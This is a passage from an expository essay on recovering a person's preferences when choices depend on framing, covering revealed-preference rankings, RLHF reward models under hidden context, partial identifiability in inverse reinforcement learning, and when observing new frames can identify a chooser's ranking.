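She never chooses y when x is available, so x P* y. Yet the best-fitting ranking, yzx, puts y above x. It requires 2 swaps, one for the choice from {x, y} and one for the choice from the full menu. P* also places z over x, so the only ranking consistent with P* is zxy. That ranking requires 10 swaps because it contradicts every choice of y over z.

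Apesteguia and Ballester give an example of the same form and explain that P* compares two options using only menus that contain both, while the swaps index uses all the data. If she has a hidden ranking, this is a reason to accept the reversal. She took y over z ten times and z over x ten times, and a ranking that puts y over z and z over x must put y over x. One choice of x points the other way. Suppose she takes the best option on the menu 90 percent of the time and otherwise picks another at random, independently on each occasion. Her choices are then about 20 million times more likely if her true ranking is yzx than if it is zxy. Bouacida and Martin call the swaps approach less conservative than P* because it uses frequencies to settle conflicts. But because P* ignores frequencies, a single slip on a menu she rarely meets can put a false comparison into it.

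The calculation assumes independence, which could fail if y was the default every time she chose from {y, z} and z was the default every time she chose from {x, z}. The twenty choices might then repeat two distortions and be little better evidence than two choices. If we count each row of the table once, zxy fits best, with 1 swap against 2 for yzx, and it agrees with P*.

Bernheim would object even if the choices were independent. He thinks we can set aside her choice of x only if she misunderstood the options, and the fact that her other choices outnumber it isn't evidence that she did. He also defines welfare by choice, so he doesn't need one ranking to explain everything she does.

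Apesteguia and Ballester suggest treating the best ranking as more credible when the index is low. When it is high, they suggest caution, perhaps by looking at smaller groups of options or adopting a model of how she chooses. Here the index is low, 2 swaps in 22 observations, compared with 13 in 30 in the tie. I don't find this reassuring when choices depend on the frame, because repeating choices under one frame also lowers the index and so can make a distorted ranking look trustworthy.

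### Pooled comparisons without the frame

Developers of chatbots face the same problem when they train on human judgements. They show people two responses to a prompt, ask which is better, and use the answers to fit a reward model, a program that gives each response a score. They then train the chatbot to produce responses with high scores. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The standard method, the Bradley-Terry model, assumes that people prefer response a to response b with probability

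1 ÷ (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a))),

where r is the score, and chooses the scores that make the observed answers most likely.

The answers come from many people, who may follow different instructions or judge in different moods, and the reward model's input usually includes none of this information. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the answers but is missing from the model's input, such as an unrecorded frame. They prove that a model trained on unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn uniformly at random, with no restriction on its scores, ranks the responses by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others.

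At the best fit, each response's average predicted chance of winning must equal the average share it actually wins. A higher score means a higher predicted chance, so the responses that win more get higher scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying equation back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, long before RLHF.

In the tied case, option a wins 60 percent of its comparisons with b and 40 percent with c, for an average of 50. The averages for b and c are 55 and 45. The reward model therefore ranks them b, a, c, although this ranking requires two more swaps than either of the best-fitting rankings. The scores are about 0.13 for b, 0 for a and −0.13 for c. They imply that b beats a 53 percent of the time, but it actually does so 40 percent of the time. Someone who saw only the scores could not tell that the comparisons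 form a cycle.

Pooling preserves unanimous comparisons. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) derives this from the Borda result. If x ranks above y in every hidden context, x beats any third option at least as often as y does, and it always beats y, so x has the higher Borda count. So when a person follows one ranking under each frame, the reward model agrees with P* wherever P* ranks two options. Where the frames disagree, the model's ranking depends on how often each frame occurred.

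The scores also hide how much each person gains or loses. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit from reading about the grants and 20 percent gain 20 units. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units. If the 20 percent gained only 1 unit, the average effect would be a loss of 0.6. In both cases, 80 percent of the comparisons favor leaving the information out, so the reward model learns the same thing. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons.

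If the hidden context is a frame, even that average may not be the right target. Unlike an average over people, which combines the interests of different people, an average over frames combines one person's distorted judgements with her undistorted ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of hidden context by training reward models on a public data set in which people had judged half of the pairs by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness judgements scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 52.4 percent of the prompts, and one trained only on the harmlessness judgements did so for 3.7 percent. A model trained on both, without labels to show which judgements were which, did so for 25.1 percent.

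One proposed remedy is to learn a range of scores for each response instead of a single number. Mixing the two kinds of judgement widened the ranges, a sign that something is missing from the data. In one version, judging each response by the bottom of its range cut the figure for harmful answers to 13.4 percent, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2 to 66.2 percent. Judging by the average gave 32.1 percent, which was worse than the ordinary method. So the benefit came from caution about disputed responses, and caution was appropriate because the dispute was about harm. The ranges don't show which context produced which judgement.

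### What pooling costs, and what could replace it

Even with noisy answers, one can't learn the ranking by average reward without information about who answered, although people presumably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows this for cases with at least two kinds of user and answers whose probabilities vary continuously with the rewards.

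Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much average utility this can lose. Suppose users' utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a user comparing a response worth 1 with a response worth 0 picks the better one 99.3 percent of the time. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 40 percent of the best achievable average utility. As users' choices become less noisy, the share that RLHF can guarantee falls to at most about half of what the best possible method can guarantee. RLHF can do far worse when developers also limit how far training may move the chatbot from its starting point, as they normally do, and how much worse depends partly on how they sample the pairs of responses. Gölz and colleagues show that a method that trains directly on win rates, without first turning them into scores, stays close to the best possible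 guarantee.

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (2025) gives a small example of such a loss. One strategy has the highest total utility over three kinds of query but is not the best for any one kind, and the Borda count does not select it.

The ranking depends on which options are compared as well as on the frames. Halpern and colleagues point out that chatbots often produce many near-copies of the same answer, and adding copies can change the Borda ranking. In the tie, b comes first. If we add two near-copies of b, each of which beats b half the time, the average for b falls to 52.5 percent and the average for a rises to 55 percent. Option a then comes first, even though nobody's preferences have changed.

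A different training rule can give a different ranking. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers replace the percentages for each pair with the majority's answer. The reward model then ranks options by how many others they beat. In the tie, each option beats one other, so all three get the same score. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design a training rule that approximates Kemeny's voting method, which selects the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements. On choices from pairs, this is the same as minimising swaps, so it would again give abc or bca.

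These rules also differ when there is a clear majority winner. Suppose 55 percent of judgements follow the ranking abc and 45 percent follow bca. Option a beats each of the others with 55 percent, so both the majority rule and Kemeny's rule put it first. The standard reward model puts b first, because b wins 72.5 percent of its comparisons on average. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures that RLHF inherits from the Borda count. Whether it is a failure here depends on where the percentages come from, which the pooled comparisons don't show. If they describe 100 people who disagree, b may be a good compromise, since nobody ranks it last. If they describe one person under two frames, and only the rarer frame reveals what she wants, b is her favourite.

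## How does reward ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning add to frame ambiguity?

The reward models trained on chatbot comparisons score one response at a time. But a person often reaches a result through a series of actions. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring from those actions what each step was worth to her. Many reward functions fit her actions, even if the frame never changes and she never makes a mistake.

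### A reward function that fits everything

In IRL a person moves between states by taking actions, and chance sometimes affects which state comes next. The reward function R(s, a, s′) gives her reward for taking action a in state s and arriving in state s′. She discounts rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay, and the discounted total is her return. A policy gives her action in every state, and it is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return. The environment consists of the states, the actions and the chances of moving from one state to another.

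Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), worked out all the reward functions for which an observed policy is optimal. There are usually many, and they always include the function that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal for a person who is indifferent to all outcomes.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the condition for rewards that depend only on the state. A policy π is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

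(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

R lists the rewards of the states, and P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. The expression (I − γP_π)⁻¹R gives the value of each state to somebody who follows the policy from then on. The condition requires that no action lead, on average, to more valuable states than the policy's own action. If R is zero, the condition becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds in every environment. Amin and Singh therefore point out that an observer cannot rule out the zero function, however many environments they try.

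They treat this and two other ambiguities as matters of representation. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes what the person does in their setting. For example, the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) are the same incentives in different units. An observer can remove these three ambiguities by choosing one set of units and assuming that the person cares about something. Other ambiguities can't be removed by convention, because they concern what she cares about.

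### Moving reward from one step to another

Suppose a man can walk to work through a park or past a shop. With γ = 0.9, either of these reward functions could explain why he goes through the park:

| Part of the walk | R | R′ |
|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 0 | 9 |
| Park to work | 10 | 0 |
| Home to shop | 4 | 4 |
| Shop to work | 5 | 5 |

The park route has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 under R and 9 + 0 = 9 under R′. The shop route has a return of 4 + 0.9 × 5 = 8.5 under both. We can't tell from his choice of route whether he likes the first half of the park walk or the second.

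The two functions differ by potential shaping, which gives each state a number Φ(s) and sets

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In the example, Φ is 10 for the park and 0 for the other places. Entering the park adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and leaving it subtracts 10, which is also worth 9 when discounted back to home.

The same cancellation happens on walks of any length. The step that enters a state adds γΦ to the reward, the next step subtracts Φ, and discounting makes the two amounts equal. After n steps only the ends are left:

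return under R′ = return under R + γⁿΦ(last state) − Φ(first state).

If Φ is zero wherever the process ends, or if the process never ends and γ is below 1, the middle term disappears. The remaining term, −Φ(first state), is the same whatever the person does, so it can't affect which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell prove in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999) that this holds in every environment. They also prove that, unless we know more about the environment, adding any other reward to R could change the best policy.

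### What different kinds of data leave open

Some changes to a reward function would go unnoticed even with unlimited data, and which changes these are depends on the kind of data (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

| Data | Changes that go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that leaves the same actions optimal |
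| A Boltzmann policy | Potential shaping, and shifts of reward between possible next states that keep the average |
| Noisy comparisons of any stretches of behaviour | Changes to the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of whole courses of behaviour | Potential shaping with the same Φ for every starting state, and changes to steps nobody can reach |

A person with a Boltzmann policy takes better actions more often but sometimes takes worse ones, and these mistakes are informative. If the walker always goes through the park, we learn only that the park route has the higher return. If he goes through the park on 62 percent of days and follows the standard Boltzmann formula, we learn that its return is higher by about 0.5. If its return were higher by 3, he would go that way on 95 percent of days.

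Noise helps with comparisons for the same reason. If a judge errs more often when two courses are close in value, the error rate reveals how much better one is than the other, whereas error-free choices reveal only which is better. This inference depends on knowing exactly how the errors arise, and Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the difference.

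Reward can shift between next states only when it can depend on where an action leads. Suppose an action leads to state 1 or state 2 with equal chances. Rewards of 4 and 6 average 5, as do rewards of 0 and 10, so a person behaves identically under either pair. If a safe alternative is worth 3, she should take the action in both cases.

Now suppose the environment changes so that the action always leads to state 1. The action is then worth 4 under one reward function and 0 under the other, so she should still take it under the first but choose the safe alternative under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the probabilities of an action's outcomes have changed, a reward function that fits the old behaviour perfectly can imply any average reward in the new environment.

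Ambiguity is harmless if it can't affect the task for which somebody needs the reward function. Let f(R) be the data that reward function R would produce, and g(R) the answer that the task requires. The data are sufficient if

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Either reward function for the walker is enough to find the best policy in the environment where the observer collected the data, because his best route under both goes through the park. But the choice between them matters when deciding which half of the path the town should repair.

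This test gives only a yes or a no, so an ambiguity that fails it may still be too small to matter. In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) instead measure how much could be lost in a given task by choosing the wrong reward function. If the only candidates in the changed environment are 4 and 0, she could lose up to 3 units by taking the action and up to 1 by refusing it.

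### Comparing short clips

Developers often collect comparisons by showing people two short clips of behaviour and asking which is better. The usual model assumes that people compare the clips' partial returns (the sum of the rewards within each clip) and make errors according to the logistic formula used in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) prove in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that comparisons made this way can fail to reveal the best policy even with unlimited data, and they identify three situations where this happens.

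If people never err, their comparisons reveal only a ranking, which isn't enough to determine choices under risk. For example, an equal chance of winning r or losing 10 is better than a safe 0 if r is 11, but worse if r is 9. In both cases, people would rank a winning clip above a safe one and a safe clip above a losing one.

Adding a constant to the reward at every step also leaves people's comparisons of equal-length clips unchanged, because both clips gain the same amount. But it can change the best policy. Suppose the reward is −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy is to get there quickly. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the best policy is now to avoid the goal for as long as possible.

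If each clip contains only one step, we can't infer the discount factor from the comparisons. Knox and colleagues note that the best-known applications to chatbots treat each response as a single step.

Skalse and colleagues found that noisy comparisons determine the reward function almost completely. This seems to contradict the point above, but they allow comparisons between clips of any length, including a single step against no steps. Such a comparison shows whether a step is worth more than nothing, which comparisons between equally long clips can't show. Skalse and colleagues also take the discount factor as given.

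Knox and colleagues propose that people judge clips by regret, meaning how far the actions fall short of the best available ones. In one example, the first clip ends before a speeding car hits a wall, and the second shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher partial return, because only the second includes a penalty. The second has less regret, and most viewers would presumably prefer it.

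Unlimited comparisons based on regret provably reveal which policies are best. In a delivery game, regret also predicted people's judgements better than partial return did. But comparisons based on regret require judges to recognise good decisions, which is harder in a game they don't know.

### What another environment can reveal

The best way to tell the walker's two reward functions apart is to change the walk and observe one more choice. Suppose both halves of each route become much longer, so that γ falls from 0.9 to 0.5 while the rewards stay the same. Under R, the park route now returns 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the shop route returns 4 + 0.5 × 5 = 6.5, so he should go past the shop. Under R′, the park route still returns 9, so he should keep going through the park.

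Each environment leaves a set of reward functions consistent with the observed behavior, and the true one must belong to all of these sets. Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can choose any transition probabilities needs only a logarithmic number of experiments to learn everything about the rewards except their units. If the observer must choose from a fixed list of environments, always picking the one expected to give the most information next is close to the best strategy. A psychologist could apply this by rebuilding a mouse's maze between trials.

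Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, study people who deliberately vary their actions, with a strength λ. If such a person takes action a in state s with probability π(a|s), then for any values v we care to assign to the states, the reward function

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (average v of the next state)

explains her behaviour exactly. With n states and k actions there are n × k rewards to find, but her behaviour supplies only n × (k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. This leaves n numbers free, one value for each state.

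Cao and colleagues show that observing her under two discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, can recover the rewards up to a constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that two environments are not sufficiently different if one set of state values in the first and another set in the second produce the same disguised reward function.

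The result assumes that rewards don't vary with the next state. Potential shaping then has to use the average potential of the next state, which depends on the transition probabilities, so a shaped reward that produces the same behavior as the original in one environment usually doesn't in another. If rewards can vary with the next state, potential shaping preserves behavior in every environment with the same discount factor. Rearranging the maze then wouldn't remove the ambiguity, although changing the discount factor still could.

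### People who change their minds

These results assume that the person discounts every step by the same factor, so the passage of time alone never changes her plans. Many experiments suggest that people instead discount hyperbolically, with a weight such as 1/(1 + t) on a reward t steps away. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) illustrates the consequences with a gym example. Buying a membership has a reward of −1, exercising −16 and enjoying the benefits 30, with each event one step after the last. Going home has a reward of 0.

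Before she buys the membership, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, which is better than going home. Once she has bought it, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is worse. What she does depends on how she handles the change:

- A resolute person sticks to the plan and exercises.
- A naïve person buys the membership, expecting to exercise, and then goes home.
- A sophisticated person foresees that she wouldn't exercise, and goes home without buying it.

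All three types have the same reward function, so an observer has to know which type a person is before he can infer her rewards from her behaviour.

Even if he knows that she is naïve, he can't tell whether exercise would be good for her. Under an alternative reward function, she gains 1 from buying the membership, loses 1 by exercising and gets no benefit afterwards. Buying is again better than going home by 1, and exercising is again worse by 1, so a noisy naïve person would buy the membership just as often and skip the gym just as often under either reward function.

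But we should give her different advice in each case. If we discount each step by a steady 0.9, the original plan is worth −1 − 14.4 + 24.3 = 8.9, so she should exercise. Under the alternative, she should buy the membership and go home, since she likes having it and gains nothing from using it. Her behaviour could therefore be a failure of self-control, or she could be getting exactly what she wants.

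Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is general. For noisy versions of all three types, each reward function has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but a different best policy under a steady discount factor. This holds in nearly every environment that ends after a limited number of steps, as long as the person's discount for the first step differs from the steady factor. For noisy naïve and sophisticated people, they also describe the whole set of counterparts, using versions of potential shaping adapted to each type.

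Bernheim objected to models of present bias on the grounds that the same choices fit several accounts of which self is mistaken. In inverse reinforcement learning, the observer may not even know that the person changed her mind, because he sees her actions but not the plans she gave up.

### When the model of behaviour is wrong

An identified set is useful only if it contains the true rewards. Suppose an observer of the naïve gym member assumes that she discounts by a constant factor of 0.9 and always acts optimally. Because she buys the membership and then goes home, he infers that buying it is worth at least 0 and that exercising, including its later benefits, is worth no more than going home. The true rewards violate both conditions, since buying is worth −1 and exercising is worth −16 + 0.9 × 30 = 11. His identified set therefore excludes the true rewards, though it includes the alternative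 in which she simply likes having a membership.

He couldn't tell from the data that anything was wrong, because the set isn't empty and watching her skip the gym a hundred more times would only make him more confident.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that every usable model of human behaviour is wrong to some extent, so the important question is whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred rewards. They cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models led to large errors and better models reduced them. Freedman and colleagues found that a mistake about which options the person had could be catastrophic in some cases. Learning the model from the same behaviour doesn't easily solve this problem, because Armstrong and Mindermann proved that such data can't separate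 the model from the rewards.

Allowing for some error makes the model less demanding. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study several people who pursue the same rewards imperfectly. The analyst sets a maximum loss for each person, measured against the best policy, and keeps the reward functions under which nobody exceeds their maximum. The analyst must first fix the scale of the rewards, because halving every reward would also halve every loss.

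Each additional person either shrinks the set or leaves it unchanged. Kim and colleagues also show that the set can come close to the one a perfect demonstrator would leave, even if none of the people observed is nearly perfect. For this to happen, the people must together make enough different mistakes, and the stated upper limits on their losses must be close to the actual losses but never below them.

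If the limit on allowed losses is too low, the analyst excludes the true reward function. With steady discounting at 0.9, the gym member gets −1 when she could have had 8.9, so she loses 9.9. A limit of 5 therefore excludes her true rewards, while a limit of 10 keeps them, along with many others. The constant reward function remains whatever the limit, because no choice causes a loss under it.

We could treat one person under two frames as two of these imperfect people, but we would then need a limit on how much the person loses under each frame. We can't infer that limit from their behaviour alone.

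### Putting the two ambiguities together

Let F be the set of reward functions left by the conflict between frames, before we consider which of them produce identical data. For each R in F, let [R] contain every reward function that would produce the same data as R. The full identified set is

⋃ [R], taken over all R in F.

Say that the walker uses a map app, and that the frame is which route the app lists first. When it lists the park route first, he goes through the park on 62 percent of days. When it lists the shop route first, he does so on only 27 percent. By the Boltzmann formula, he acts as if the park route were better by about 0.5 in one case and worse by about 1 in the other. If we assume that one of the displays reveals his true rewards, but not which, these four reward functions are among those that remain:

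| Display that is right | He likes the second half of the park walk | He likes the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Park first | park 0 then 10, shop 4 then 5 | park 9 then 0, shop 4 then 5 |
| Shop first | park 0 then 10, shop 5.5 then 5 | park 9 then 0, shop 5.5 then 5 |

The conflict between the displays creates the two rows, and potential shaping creates the two columns. Evidence that one display misleads him would rule out a row but leave both columns, because each route has the same return under both reward functions in a row.

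Longer walks can rule out a column. Suppose γ falls to 0.5 again and switching displays still shifts the comparison by 1.5. If he likes the second half of the park walk, the shop route is better by 1.5 or 3 as he sees it, depending on the display, so he will usually take it. If he likes the first half, the park route is better by 2.5 or 1, so he will usually take that one. We can then learn from his usual route which column is right, but not which row, because we still don't know which display to trust.

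A change in the environment changes the stakes for a person, so she can sensibly choose differently even though her reward function stays the same. Data from several environments therefore narrow the set of possible reward functions. A change of frame does not change the stakes, so a different choice is a sign of distortion, and data from several frames may contradict each other.

There is an exception if the analyst knows how a frame distorts the rewards. Suppose a display is known to double the weight the walker puts on the first half of each route. In the top row of the table, the shop route would seem worth 12.5 in either column, while the park route would seem worth 18 if he likes the first half of the park walk and 9 if he likes the second. His choice would reveal the column, just as it did when the walk became longer.

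It isn't always obvious whether a change is to the environment or the frame. For example, a pension default that takes effort to leave is partly a feature of the environment. An analyst who mistook the longer walk for a frame would treat the walker's switch from the park to the shop as a reversal. P* would then leave the routes unranked, even though the switch is good evidence about what he likes.

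The opposite mistake is harder to detect. Suppose the walker always takes whichever route the app lists first, and an analyst who assumes optimal behaviour treats the two displays as two environments. The walker's choice under one display then implies that the park route is at least as good as the shop route, and his choice under the other implies the reverse. In the three-option example, where we left ties aside, such a conflict emptied the identified set and so exposed the false assumption. Here ties are allowed, so the set still contains every reward function that makes the two routes equally good, including zero everywhere, and the analyst concludes that the walker doesn't care which route he takes.

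## Can observing new frames always settle the matter?

An analyst who doesn't know which display of the walker's map app to trust can try more displays, but how much this helps depends on what he knows about how displays distort choice. If he has no model of the distortion, admitting a new frame can only remove comparisons from P*. If he knows the distortion function, a new frame can only shrink the identified set, but the set may stop shrinking while several rankings remain. If he has to infer the distortion from the same choices, even observing every possible frame won't settle what the walker wants.

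### The same frames, admitted or observed

One of Benkert and Netzer's examples, about an online shopper, shows how different the first two cases can be. A search engine displays four products, a, b, c and d, two on each of two pages. Some may be out of stock or too expensive, so her menu varies. If she can buy anything on the first page, she takes the best of what she can buy there and never looks at the second page. Otherwise she takes the best one she can buy on the second. The frame is the pair of products on the first page.

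Suppose a shopper's true ranking of four products is c, a, b, d. With a and b on the first page and c and d on the second, she acts as if her ranking were a, b, c, d. She takes a over c only because c is on the second page. But the pages don't affect how she compares two products on the same page, so an analyst who knows how she searches can infer that she prefers a to b and c to d. Six of the 24 possible rankings satisfy both conditions.

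If the engine then puts a and d first, he learns that she prefers a to d and c to b, and four rankings remain. If it puts a and c first, he learns that she prefers c to a and b to d, and only her true ranking remains.

| First page | Ranking she acts on | Rankings that respect P* | Rankings that fit the search model |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | abcd | 1 | 6 |
| a, d | adcb | 6 | 4 |
| a, c | cabd | 8 | 1 |

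The last two columns move in opposite directions. After the first frame, P* contains every comparison in the ranking abcd, which is wrong. After the second, it contains only the comparisons that put a above b, c and d, which is still wrong. The third frame removes a over c, and the true ranking is then among the eight that respect P*.

For the analyst with the model, the three displayed rankings don't conflict, because a single true ranking explains them all. His identified set contains every ranking r for which

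d(r, f) = the ranking she displayed under f, for every observed frame f.

Each new frame adds a condition, so it can remove rankings but can't bring any back, and it may remove none. Suppose the engine had followed the first display with c and d on the first page. The same products would have shared a page, and the shopper would have acted on cdab whichever of the six rankings was hers.

### When do enough frames leave one ranking?

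A frame separates two rankings if people with those rankings would behave differently under it. Observing every frame therefore identifies the true ranking exactly when each other ranking is separated from it by at least one frame. An analyst who doesn't yet know the true ranking can be sure of this only if, in the model, each pair of rankings has at least one frame that separates them.

The search model meets this condition whenever there are at least three products. Any two distinct rankings order at least one pair of products differently, and a frame that puts those two products on the same page separates the rankings.

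Distortion can even distinguish reward functions that rational behaviour would not. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example in which two rewards of unknown size lie near a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whatever the sizes are, so her path reveals nothing about them. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows that she is an optimist learns which reward is larger.

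The satisficer introduced at the beginning, who takes the first available option that is one of her two true favourites, fails the condition. Her ranking could be either acbd or cabd, and the only new frames are new orders of presentation. Whichever ranking is hers, she acts on acbd if a comes before c and on cabd if c comes before a. Observing her choices under new orders therefore cannot show which ranking is hers.

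In fact the analyst learns everything he can about her ranking from the first order he tries. Benkert and Netzer describe the reason with what they call the frame-cancellation property:

d(d(r, f₁), f₂) = d(r, f₂).

If frame 1 distorts a ranking and frame 2 then distorts the result, the final ranking is the same as under frame 2 alone. The analyst can therefore predict what the chooser will do under frame 2 by applying that frame to the ranking she displays under frame 1. Observing her choices under frame 2 may confirm his model, but it can't rule out any candidate that was consistent with her choices under frame 1.

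A satisficer who can't go back to earlier options, and so takes the last one on the list if none was good enough, also has this property. So does somebody who always takes the default when there are two options. Benkert and Netzer cover all these cases with a person who divides the options into groups, from best to worst. She can tell options in different groups apart, but within a group the frame decides. With four options, the number of rankings that remain depends on the sizes of her groups:

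| Sizes of the groups, best first | Example | Rankings that remain |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | Ordinary rational choice | 1 |
| 2, 1, 1 | The satisficer who can go back | 2 |
| 2, 2 | The satisficer who can't go back | 4 |
| 4 | The frame decides everything | 24 |

An employee who keeps whatever default she is given fits the last row, except that she has only two options and two possible rankings. Switching her default back and forth for years would not rule out either ranking. But under the earlier inertia model, an employee who gains enough from joining will join under either default, which reveals her ranking.

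### Choosing a frame for somebody else

Benkert and Netzer want to know a person's ranking so they can find the frame that helps that person most. They count one frame as at least as good as another if, for every ranking still in the identified set and every menu, the person chooses at least as well under the first frame as under the second. The set can contain several rankings because the analyst doesn't know which one is true, not because the person has several selves who must agree. New data can therefore make frames easier to compare by ruling out rankings.

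With frame cancellation, observing choices can never show that one frame is worse than another. The ranking a person displays under any frame could be her true one, in which case that frame causes no mistakes. For example, an order that puts a before c is perfect for her if she likes a best, but the opposite order is perfect if she likes c best.

In other models, an observer can rule out a frame without identifying the person's true ranking. Suppose her true ranking is either abcd or bacd, and in either case she acts on abcd under frame 1, bacd under frame 2 and abdc under frame 3. Her choices don't reveal which ranking is hers, so the observer can't tell whether frame 1 or frame 2 is better for her. But he can rule out frame 3, because it leads to every mistake that frame 1 does and also puts d above c, which is wrong under both rankings.

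The searching shopper is easier to help. After two frames, the four remaining rankings all have a and c as the two best products. If those two are on the first page, she makes no mistakes under any of the four. So the analyst already knows the best page, although he doesn't yet know which of a and c she prefers. (Showing her that page would tell him, and would settle b and d as well.)

Benkert and Netzer prove that enough data can reveal a best frame if and only if enough data can reveal the true ranking. They assume that every ranking has at least one frame that leaves it undistorted. Suppose people with two different rankings chose the same way under every frame. Data could then reveal a best frame only if that frame caused no mistakes for either ranking. But people who make no mistakes follow their own rankings, so the two groups would choose differently under that frame, which is a contradiction.

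In inverse reinforcement learning, too, rewards can be useful without being fully identified. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a proof that, even without full identification, data from sufficiently different environments can guarantee that what a program learned carries over to a new environment.

The satisficer passes over better products because she is easily satisfied, and the searcher does so because she looks at too few. This difference determines whether an analyst can ever find a frame that is best for the chooser. Netzer told the University of Zurich's news service that the success of nudging depends greatly on how we view the decision process.

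### How many frames?

With four products and two to a page, two well-chosen frames always reveal the best page. The analyst starts with any first page, say a and b, and learns the chooser's order within each page. Suppose she prefers a to b and c to d. He then puts a and d on the first page, which leaves b and c on the second. If she prefers d to a, the best two are c and d. If she prefers a to d, the answer depends on the second page. The best two are a and c if she prefers c to b, and a and b if she prefers b to c.

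Benkert and Netzer show that two frames are also enough for longer lists, except when the first page holds exactly half of the products and that half is an odd number, in which case three are needed. The smallest such case with more than one product per page is six products in pages of three.

Other models can require far more frames. As long as two candidates remain and some frame separates them, observing that frame removes at least one. So if a model allows the analyst to identify every ranking of n options, n! − 1 frames are always enough. That is 23 frames for four options and 3,628,799 for ten. Benkert and Netzer construct a model that can require all of them, because each frame either confirms one particular ranking or rules out only that one. The model is artificial, but it shows that being able to learn a ranking in principle may be of little use in practice.

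These counts come from the 2015 working paper. The abstract of the 2016 revision also mentions results on the quantity of information, but the abstract of the article published in 2018 mentions only Benkert and Netzer's results on which models make nudging possible.

The counts also assume that the analyst can see which frame the person faces. Suppose he can't see a shopper's mood. A shopper who prefers x takes x when cheerful and y when tired, while one who prefers y always takes y. Seeing her take x once proves that she prefers x, but no number of visits can prove that she prefers y, because she might have been tired every time. Many visits would make that unlikely if he knew how often people are tired, but he would have to assume this too, because he can't observe it.

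### Two candidate mechanisms

So far the analyst has known the distortion function. If he knows only that it is one of several, he has to identify the function and the ranking together. He may then be unable to identify the ranking, even if knowing which function applies would always let him do so.

Suppose there are two options, x and y, and only two frames. According to one theory, people choose the option they prefer under frame 1 and the other option under frame 2. According to a second theory, they choose the option they prefer under frame 2 and the other option under frame 1. Under either theory, we could infer a person's ranking from a single choice. But if she chooses x under frame 1 and y under frame 2, the first theory implies that she prefers x and the second implies that she prefers y. Both frames are already in the data, so there is no new frame to observe.

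Benkert and Netzer show that if the analyst can identify every ranking under one distortion function, he can add to the list the possibility that the person is perfectly rational and still identify every ranking.

Suppose the analyst now considers every possible distortion function. With two options and two frames, a function specifies what someone who prefers x chooses under each frame, and likewise for someone who prefers y. That makes four entries with two possible values each, so there are 16 functions. Again the chooser takes x under frame 1 and y under frame 2. If she prefers x, her choices determine two of the entries and leave the other two free, so four functions fit. If she prefers y, four functions also fit. With a third frame there are 64 functions, of which eight fit each preference, and the two counts remain equal however many frames we add.

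Benkert and Netzer assume that every ranking has at least one frame that leaves it undistorted. In the two-frame case, this removes one of the four functions on each side, so the tie remains. If she had taken x under both frames, the assumption would have settled the matter, because somebody who prefers y would have taken y under at least one of them. So once the analyst has observed every frame, the assumption implies that consistent choosers choose what they prefer, but it doesn't determine which choice to believe when somebody reverses.

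### Any reward function fits any behaviour

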